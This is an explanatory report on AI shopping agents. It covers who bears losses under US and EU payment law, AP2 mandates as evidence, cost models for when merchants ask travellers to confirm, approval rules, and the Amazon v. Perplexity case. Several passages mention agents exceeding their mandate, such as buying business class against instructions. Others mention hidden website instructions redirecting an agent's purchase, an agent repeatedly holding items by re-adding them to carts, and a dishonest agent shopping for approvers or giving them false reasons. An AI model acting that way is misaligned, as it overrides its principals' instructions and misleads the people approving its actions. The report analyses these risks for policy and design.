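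A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* reports that fraudulent card payments far outnumber other fraudulent payments, and suggests that criminals may be exploiting the exemptions. The number of cases alone doesn't prove this, since people use cards for so many small purchases. The figures cover 2022 to 2024, before agents made many purchases, so they can't show whether agents' purchases are riskier than people's.

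### Who pays in the United States when an agent goes too far

The answer depends on how the traveller paid. The rules themselves are settled, but how they apply to AI agents mostly isn't.

Regulation E covers debit card transactions and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Under the rule, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer does not benefit from it. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss is liable for at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500, and a consumer who leaves an unauthorised transfer on a statement unreported for more than 60 days can lose much more.

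These limits don't protect a consumer who gave someone else the card. If the traveller lends a debit card to a cousin to buy a coach ticket and the cousin buys business class, the traveller pays the business-class fare. Under the official commentary, the traveller remains liable for the cousin's purchases until the traveller tells the bank that the cousin may no longer use the card.

Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Its commentary has the same rule about a person who exceeds the permission they received, and it treats a purchase made with apparent authority as authorised.

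It isn't clear whether an AI agent is legally like the cousin. Both regulations refer to a "person", which means a human being or an organisation. The agent is neither, but the company that runs it is an organisation, and the traveller may have given that company the card details. On this reading, the traveller pays for the business-class ticket. An agent that runs on the traveller's own laptop is more like a tool, and a bank would probably argue that the traveller used it to make the purchase, in which case the traveller also pays.

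The traveller has a stronger case if hidden instructions on a website made the agent buy a ticket for a stranger. The stranger had no authority, and the traveller got no benefit. The bank could reply that the traveller had given the agent access to the card and so accepted the risk. The text of the regulations doesn't settle which argument should win.

A mandate could help the traveller here. An airline that has received a signed mandate for coach can't easily claim that it reasonably believed the agent could buy business class. The bank may also have seen the $500 limit in the payment mandate. It is unclear whether this would overcome the rule about the cousin, because the commentary's test is whether the cardholder has ended the person's permission, not whether the cardholder limited it.

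### Business transfers

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which the states have adopted, governs wire transfers between businesses and generally leaves consumer transfers to federal rules. A company and its bank often agree on a security procedure, such as a code or a call to a second employee. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the company is normally bound by the payment order even if nobody there authorised it.

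The company can avoid the loss if it proves that the order came neither from anyone it had trusted with payments nor from anyone who got access through a source it controlled. This will rarely help when the company's own agent sent the order. Suppose Acme gives an agent its bank login, and the agent sends $40,000 to the wrong supplier. If the agent passed the agreed checks, Acme probably bears the loss and has to recover the money from the supplier.

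But Article 4A has a separate rule for procedures meant to detect errors such as payments to the wrong recipient, excessive amounts and duplicates. Acme doesn't have to pay for the mistake if it followed the procedure and the bank would have caught the error if it had too. Suppose Acme and the bank have agreed that the bank will call Acme's finance director about any new recipient. If the bank skips the call and the director would have spotted the wrong supplier, the bank bears the loss. A business that uses agents therefore has a good reason to put its confirmation requirements in its contract with the bank.

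### The chance to correct an error

The payment rules determine whether the customer or the bank bears the loss. A separate law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, can affect whether the purchase binds the traveller. It allows software to form contracts even when no human reviews them, so the airline doesn't need to show that a person saw the booking.

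Like Article 4A, Section 10 protects a party that followed an agreed procedure for detecting errors when the other party didn't. It also lets an individual dealing with another party's automated system avoid the effect of their own error if the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must tell the other party promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it. The airline can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

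The rule clearly fits a traveller who presses the wrong button on an airline's website and never gets a chance to review the order. It fits an agent's mistake less well, because the section refers to an error "made by the individual" and the official comment describes the rule as limited to human error. A lawyer for the traveller could argue that the human error was the ambiguous instruction, "go ahead and book it", or the decision to trust the agent, but that argument stretches the text.

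Section 10 nevertheless gives the airline a reason to ask for confirmation. If its system shows the traveller "Business class, $1,200" and offers a way to go back, the traveller has had an opportunity to correct the error and can't easily use this rule. It's less clear whether showing the page to the agent would be enough, so it's safer for the airline to show it to the traveller.

The quickest remedy for the flight may be to cancel it within 24 hours. For bookings made at least a week before departure, US rules require an airline either to allow this without penalty or to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment. If the airline offers cancellation, a traveller who notices the business-class ticket that evening can get the full $1,200 back, even if the ticket is otherwise non-refundable. This is another reason to send the traveller a clear notice after every purchase an agent makes.

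### Consent and refunds in Europe

In the European Union, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used the card or passed the bank's checks doesn't necessarily prove that the payer authorised the payment. These rules protect the traveller somewhat more than the US rules do, but consent in the agreed form still counts even if the traveller misread the screen.

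One European refund rule could suit open mandates. A payer has eight weeks to ask for a refund of an authorised payment that the merchant initiated if the authorisation didn't specify the exact amount and the final amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. Suppose the traveller had paid about €480 for flights to Madrid for years, then let an airline charge a saved card for "a flight to Madrid", and the airline charged €1,200. The traveller would have a plausible claim, though a weaker one if they had signed a €1,500 limit. The rule may not apply if the agent started the payment instead of the airline.

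The table separates the settled rules from the questions that agents raise.

| What happened | Settled rule | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the traveller's card number | The law limits or removes the traveller's liability, with conditions | Few that concern agents |
| The agent bought business class despite an instruction to buy coach | In the US, a cardholder pays for a person who exceeds their permission | Whether an AI agent or its company counts as that person |
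| Hidden instructions made the agent buy a stranger's ticket | A payment without authority or benefit is unauthorised | Whether giving the agent the card counts as authority |
| A company's agent paid the wrong supplier | The company usually pays if the bank followed the agreed procedure | How courts will judge procedures that an agent can complete alone |
| The traveller confirmed business class by mistake | The payment is authorised | Whether the traveller had a fair chance to correct the error |

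### Mandates as evidence

AP2's first version included a guide to the evidence in common disputes. The guide was not binding, because each payment network sets its own liability rules. If an agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the basket, the signed cart mandate shows that the user accepted the blue ones. If the agent buys them without asking the user to approve the basket, the network can compare the purchase with the user's intent mandate. The user, the merchant or the bank should usually be accountable, and the agent only when one of its important decisions was wrong.

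Comparing the purchase with the mandate reveals when an agent has ignored its mandate, for example by buying business class when the mandate allows only coach. The comparison can't reveal a misunderstanding that the agent wrote into the mandate, because the purchase then matches the mandate. The traveller's original words would show the mistake, but they are in the conversation with the agent, which the airline and the bank don't normally see. Saving that conversation can help the traveller prove what they asked for.

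Version 0.2 also splits the evidence between companies. According to AP2, the merchant and the shopping agent can supply the checkout mandate, which shows what the traveller bought. The wallet, the card network and the payment processor have the payment mandate, which shows the amount and the payee. This protects the traveller's privacy, because the bank doesn't need to know every item in a basket. But in a dispute about the cabin, the bank has to get the checkout mandate from either the airline or the agent's company, and both may want the traveller to lose. AP2 describes automatic retrieval as useful, but the specification doesn't cover it or set rules for how long to keep the records.

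## When the challenger and the delegating principal disagree

A traveller can answer the airline's question and still not get the ticket. The traveller may think the question was unnecessary, or the airline may have an objection that no answer would remove. Payment rules determine who bears the loss after a bad sale, but rarely whether the sale should go ahead.

### Five kinds of disagreement

| Disagreement | In the flight booking | Who should have the last word | What can break the deadlock |
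|---|---|---|---|
| The principal says an earlier permission is enough | The traveller has allowed coach tickets under $500, and the airline asks about one at $480 | The airline, unless it agreed to honour the permission | A booking that clearly falls within the permission |
| The principal confirms and the target still refuses | The traveller approves business class, and the airline suspects that a thief controls the account | The airline, unless a law or contract obliges it to sell | A short hold on the seat, and a recorded refusal with a reason |
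| One approver says yes and another says no | The traveller wants business class, and the travel manager won't pay for it | Whoever has authority over the disputed part | A coach seat, or a third approver if both have the same authority |
| People dispute who may confirm | Two managers at Acme each claim the travel budget | Acme, whose money it is | The traveller pays personally and claims the money back |
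| Delay itself does the harm | The last seat may sell while the airline waits | The traveller, through an instruction left in advance, or else the airline's published default | A refundable ticket or a paid hold |

The airline usually decides whether to act, because it runs the booking system, while the traveller decides whether to buy. AP2's first version reflected both roles. Its principles made the user "the ultimate authority", but any party to a payment could challenge it, and merchants could keep lists of the agents they trusted. These rules are consistent if the user's authority covers only the user's side of the sale, so that a traveller can always stop a purchase but can't make an airline sell.

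If the airline itself accepted the traveller's standing permission, it should have to name something that has changed since, such as a password reset the night before, when it asks the traveller to confirm. If the permission is a document from the agent's company, the airline never agreed to rely on it and can reasonably ask for confirmation. Schrock's draft offers a way to settle beforehand any disagreement about whether a permission is too old. An agent's evidence of its authority can include when someone last knew it to be valid, and a company checking that evidence can set a maximum age. The company must then treat the evidence as stale if the time is missing, in the future or too long ago. If the airline published a limit of 24 hours, the agent could renew its evidence before it starts shopping.

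An agent can often avoid the disagreement by making a narrower request. If the airline's only doubt is whether the permission covers non-refundable fares, the agent can book a refundable coach seat for under $500 without settling the dispute.

A traveller's confirmation shows that they want the ticket, but not that the account is safe, that the sale is legal or that the airline deals with agents. United Airlines cites security and regulatory reasons for barring unauthorised agents from searching for, booking or buying tickets, according to Inc. Russia. A traveller can't waive a regulation that binds the airline. eBay's user agreement prohibits agents that place orders without human review, according to The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access* (2026), so a human's confirmation would at least satisfy that rule.

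Some refusals are accidental. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that websites may mistake an agent for a scraper, a program that copies content in bulk. The record of a refusal should therefore include the action, the reason and anything that would change the answer. A traveller could then see whether the airline requires a fresh login or never sells to agents, in which case they can buy the ticket themselves.

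Holding the seat in the meantime keeps the sale possible but stops other customers from buying the seat. According to The Paypers, The Verge found in October 2026 that Meta's agent Muse could hold items on The RealReal, a second-hand designer site, by repeatedly adding them to a user's cart. The RealReal then updated its bot system. An airline should probably let an agent hold a seat once, for a fixed time.

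When the traveller approves business class and the travel manager refuses, the airline shouldn't sell the ticket on Acme's account, even if a third person sides with the traveller. If two managers dispute which of them controls the budget, the airline will have trouble judging who is right. Acme can prevent this problem by giving the airline an ordered list of approvers. If the list is out of date, the traveller can pay with a personal card, though Acme may never reimburse them.

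The delay may come from the airline rather than from a traveller who hasn't answered. A fraud review that ends on Monday has the same effect as refusing a Saturday flight, so the airline should tell the traveller at once so that they can book elsewhere. A hold is worth paying for in such cases. In the earlier cost example, the risk of losing a good booking through delay accounted for $2.94 of the cost of asking, so a hold that removed this risk would be worth up to that amount.

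### How divided costs produce disagreement

The basic cost rule added up everyone's gains and losses, but the airline decides whether to ask for confirmation, and it mainly counts its own. Reid and colleagues expect misaligned incentives to cause new failures when several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment. The flight booking example shows how this can happen even when no one acts in bad faith.

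Suppose a good booking's $60 value consists of $40 to the traveller and $20 to the airline, and the traveller bears the whole $0.50 cost of attention. Let s be the share of the loss from a wrong booking that falls on the airline. With the same letters as before, the airline gains from asking when

s·p·d·L > (1 − p)·a·$20

and the traveller gains when

(1 − s)·p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·a·$40

With 2% of bookings wrong, a question prevents $4.80 of loss on average. The table shows how the two sides divide it.

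| The airline's share of the loss | The airline saves | Asking costs the airline | The traveller saves | Asking costs the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.48 | $0.98 | $4.32 | $2.46 |
| 100% | $4.80 | $0.98 | $0 | $2.46 |

If the airline bears 10% of the loss from a wrong booking, it won't ask the traveller to confirm, even though asking would save the traveller $4.32 at a cost of $2.46. If the airline bears the whole loss, it will ask, but the traveller would rather it didn't because they have no loss to avoid. Making the airline pay for every mistake can also lead it to ask too often. When only 0.5% of bookings are wrong, asking still saves the airline $1.20 per booking and costs it about $1.00, so it asks. Together, the airline and the traveller spend $3.49 to prevent a $1.20 loss, which wastes about $2.29 per booking.

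Solving the two formulas for p gives the error rate above which each side wants a question to be asked. If we count everyone's costs, asking is worthwhile when the error rate is above about 1.4%.

| The airline's share of the loss | The airline wants to ask above | The traveller wants a question above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| About 28.5% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 0.4% | Never |

The two sides agree when the airline bears 28.5% of the loss because it also bears 28.5% of the cost of asking. A party that bears the same fraction of the loss and the cost wants a question exactly when the question is worthwhile overall. Nobody could calculate that share precisely for a real airline, but an estimate is enough. At an error rate of 2%, both sides want the question if the airline bears between about 20% and 49% of the loss.

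Companies divide these losses very differently. Best Buy's terms make customers responsible for what their agents do, according to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox*, while American Express protects cardholders against some charges that result from an agent's mistake. On this model, a shop with terms like Best Buy's has less reason to ask its customers for confirmation, although returns and complaints still cost it money.

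Wrong purchases may also be common enough that even a shop with a small share would ask. NDTV Profit reports that Visa tested 22 AI models from 12 laboratories as shopping agents, and that they failed in about 43% of runs. In more than half of those failures, or over 21% of all runs, the agent bought something that didn't match the customer's requirements. That is far above the 4% at which an airline with a 10% share starts asking. However, the test tasks may be harder than those people give their agents, so the figure is a poor estimate of the error rate in ordinary use.

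An airline and a traveller can both consider all the consequences of requiring confirmation and still disagree about the error rate. The airline may see that 2% of bookings by agents are wrong, while the traveller has used one careful agent for a year and puts its rate at 0.5%. Asking for confirmation would then be justified at the airline's rate but not at the traveller's. A record of how often this traveller's confirmed bookings turned out wrong would help resolve the disagreement more than an argument about principle.

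### Every yes, or any yes

An airline that asks two people needs a rule for combining their answers. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares two such rules. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every evaluator approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. Which rule does better depends on the mix of projects and on how well the evaluators judge them.

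Suppose two independent checks each wrongly refuse 5% of good requests and approve 40% of bad ones. If both must approve a request, the rule blocks 9.75% of good requests (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) and passes 16% of bad ones (0.4 × 0.4). If either approval is enough, the rule blocks 0.25% of good requests but passes 64% of bad ones.

The table adds the average loss per request for two bookings from earlier examples. The ordinary booking has a 2% chance of being wrong and loses $400 if it is. The suspicious one has a 30% chance of being wrong and loses $720 if it is. In both cases, blocking a good request loses $60. The figures leave out the approvers' time and the cost of delay.

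| Rule | Good requests blocked | Bad requests passed | Average loss, ordinary booking | Average loss, suspicious booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 5% | 40% | $6.14 | $89 |
| Both must say yes | 9.75% | 16% | $7.01 | $39 |
| Either yes is enough | 0.25% | 64% | $5.27 | $138 |
| Two out of three must say yes | 0.7% | 35.2% | $3.24 | $76 |

For the ordinary booking, requiring both approvals is worse than asking one person, because 98% of requests are good and each extra check blocks some of them. For the suspicious booking, requiring both cuts the loss by more than half. A company should therefore save dual approval for requests that are both dangerous and fairly likely to be wrong. Accepting either person's approval also lets a dishonest agent keep asking until somebody agrees, a weakness these figures don't include.

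Requiring approval from two of three people reduces both kinds of error compared with a single check. It takes less time than it seems to, because the airline needs the third person only when the first two disagree, which would happen in about 10% of ordinary bookings. This works among people with the same authority, such as three managers who share a budget, but it would be wrong to let two managers outvote the traveller on whether the traveller wants to fly.

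All these figures assume that each approver misses errors independently of the other, but approvers who share the same information are more likely to miss the same ones. Suppose both see a screen that leaves out the cabin, and 30% of all errors are in the cabin. Neither approver can catch those. If each independently misses one in seven of the remaining errors, each still misses 40% overall, but both now miss 30% + 70% × 1/7 × 1/7, or about 31%, of bad requests. That is almost twice the 16% in the table.

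If an agent gives a reason for involving humans, Schrock's draft requires every approver to sign the same reason. The agent therefore can't tell one manager that the fare is urgent and another that it is routine, but a false and convincing reason would mislead all of them. Approvers would be more independent if one worked from the airline's signed record and another from the traveller's original words.

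### Many challengers, one person's attention

A person who uses 20 services, each of which asks three 30-second questions a day, spends 30 minutes a day answering them. Each service's questions take only 90 seconds, so its operator can sincerely say that they are no burden.

The greater harm may be that each question makes people less careful with the others. In an invented example, a person who gets one question a day notices 60% of errors, and each additional daily question lowers that rate by 0.7 percentage points. Every request otherwise has the same figures as the ordinary flight booking, including a cost of $3.44 per question in attention and delay.

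| Questions a day | Errors noticed | Loss prevented | Cost of asking | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 51.6% | $53.66 | $44.72 | $8.94 |
| 25 | 43.2% | $86.40 | $86.00 | $0.40 |
| 60 | 18.7% | $89.76 | $206.40 | −$116.64 |

Thirteen questions a day is the best number in this example. But a service that follows the cost rule considers only its own question, and until the 25th question each new one prevents slightly more loss than it costs. By then almost all the benefit is gone, even though every service followed a sensible rule and counted the traveller's costs as well as its own. Fishing boats that share a lake can overfish it in the same way. Services that ignore the traveller's costs would ask many more questions.

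A shared record of completed confirmations, such as the one in AP2's first version, removes duplicate questions. If a quarter of the 60 questions concern something the person has already confirmed for another company, a shared record cuts the daily total to 45 questions and the time to 22.5 minutes. But a single careless yes can then satisfy several companies that would otherwise have checked separately. The record would also reveal to each company what the person does elsewhere, unless it disclosed only whether a particular action had been confirmed.

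Combining questions into one evening list saves the time spent opening each message, but it delays the requests. Suppose a list halves the cost of attention to $0.25 and doubles the chance of losing a good booking to 10%. The cost of asking then rises from $3.44 to $6.13. A list works well for choices that can wait, such as which newsletters to cancel, but poorly for buying an airline ticket.

Services could also pay a charge for each question. When a person gets 13 questions a day, each question lowers the value of each of the other 12 by 5.6 cents, or about 67 cents in total. If services already accounted for all the other costs, a charge of 67 cents would make them stop at 13.

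A charge can also keep the airline that bears the whole loss from asking too often. At an error rate of 0.5%, any charge above about 21 cents would stop it from asking. At 2%, it would keep asking unless the charge exceeded $3.82. So even a quite inaccurate charge could discourage the wasteful questions without stopping the useful ones.

But a charge makes things worse when the airline bears only 10% of the loss, because that airline already asks too little. The traveller would have to pay it at least $0.50 a question to make asking worthwhile. The division of losses therefore has to be settled before a charge is introduced. Legally required confirmations would need to be exempt, and the money shouldn't simply go to the person who answers, because someone whose payment more than made up for the trouble of answering would benefit from using an agent that looks suspicious. These calculations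 use invented figures, and a real charge might mainly give small companies a reason to skip safety checks.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the best-known dispute over whether a user's permission is enough, Amazon sued Perplexity in California in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser contains an assistant that logs in to customers' Amazon accounts and shops at their direction. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent and that its use broke Amazon's terms of service. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

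Amazon argued that customers can't give away permission that belongs to Amazon. It had a precedent in Facebook v. Power Ventures. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2016 that a platform may revoke another company's access even when users have shared their passwords with that company. Amazon also said that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop and that its system created security risks.

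Perplexity replied that people should be free to choose the AI they use, and that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising, which an agent doesn't look at. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* includes both companies' statements. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, were among the organisations that supported Perplexity on appeal.

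In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet agent off Amazon while Amazon's case against the company continued. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold within days, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

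On 4 August, a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the order. Their decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's machine then communicates with Amazon, so the panel concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the help of a tool. In Power Ventures, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The panel also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

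The panel found Amazon's evidence of harm weak as well. Amazon had claimed that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, and Cooley reports that the judges considered this abstract. They also found the security concerns unconvincing. That reasoning doesn't rule out a challenge from a company with better evidence.

The ruling helps Perplexity but doesn't establish that a user's permission is enough. The panel said it wasn't creating a general legal regime for agents, and it left open claims based on contract or other wrongs. The result might be different for an agent that acted more independently or whose company contacted Amazon's servers directly. In a footnote, the panel said Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. A shopper who uses a forbidden agent could therefore face a claim from Amazon even if the agent's maker doesn't.

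Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, worries that if courts enforce every such term, people will risk liability for ordinary browsing unless they first research what each site permits. But he also says that Amazon clearly stated it didn't want these agents, and that website operators need some power to exclude hostile visitors. He expects operators to claim more of that power than they need.

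On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon amended its complaint, and Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss it. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026).

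*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 1 December 2026) reported that the judge had narrowed the suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The August ruling depended on how one version of the assistant communicated with Amazon, so a version that works differently could lead to a different ruling. As of early December 2026, no court has made a final decision on the merits.

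Amazon has kept refusing agents by other means. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Amazon banned Meta's Muse in September, while Shopify welcomed it. According to NDTV Profit, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said the company could work with outside agents on suitable commercial terms. This suggests that money is part of the objection, although a company can want both payment and security. A customer's approval of a purchase therefore doesn't give the agent access to the store.

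### A right to delegate

Zhang and Xu propose that account holders should have a "delegation right", which would let them use an agent for things they may already do by hand. Their definition has four conditions:

- The user can revoke the agent's access.
- The agent acts as the user's representative and doesn't become a new account holder.
- The agent can't do anything that the user couldn't do.
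- The right concerns only how someone uses an account, by hand or through an agent, and gives no one a new entitlement.

A traveller with an airline account could therefore send an agent to buy a ticket, but the agent couldn't open an account for someone the airline had banned. The right also wouldn't let an agent get around payment security or the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, and it wouldn't require the airline to build a special interface.

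The economic argument is that a platform's veto discourages useful investment. In a simplified example with invented figures, an agent company can spend $40,000 to make its agent work well with one airline, which would create $90,000 of value. Zhang and Xu use a bargaining rule called the Shapley value, which pays each party the average value it adds across every order in which the parties could join. If the airline can block the agent, the project needs all three parties, so the company, its users and the airline each get $30,000. The company would lose $10,000, so it doesn't invest. If the airline can't block the agent, and the company and its users can create the full value without the airline's consent, they get $45,000 each and the company gains $5,000 by investing.

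The most serious objection is that users can consent only to their own risks. Suppose another $10,000 of safety work would prevent $15,000 of harm to the airline and its other customers. The work is worth doing, but an agent company that bears none of the harm saves money by skipping it, and the traveller's permission doesn't change that. Zhang and Xu accept this objection, which is why they prefer certified delegation. They also find platform control more attractive where the harm to others outweighs what users and agents contribute.

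With certification, part of the disagreement becomes about who writes and applies the standard. Target has a list of approved agents, including its own and those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Inc. Russia. These agents can log in, place orders and start returns with a user's permission. But Target can change the list whenever it likes, so an agent company that invests in qualifying still faces the veto that Zhang and Xu want to limit. An independent certifier could remove that veto, but it would have to retest agents as their models changed, and large companies could afford the tests more easily than small ones.

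A delegation right also wouldn't exempt agents from challenges. If people have to confirm a $1,200 ticket on the airline's page, a right to do through an agent what they may do themselves doesn't let the agent skip that step. A confirmation required only of customers who use agents is harder to justify, and under certified delegation the airline should have to identify a risk that the certificate doesn't cover. One such risk is that the agent misunderstands the traveller. An agent can meet every standard for security, revocation and record-keeping and still misinterpret "go ahead and book it" as a request for business class.
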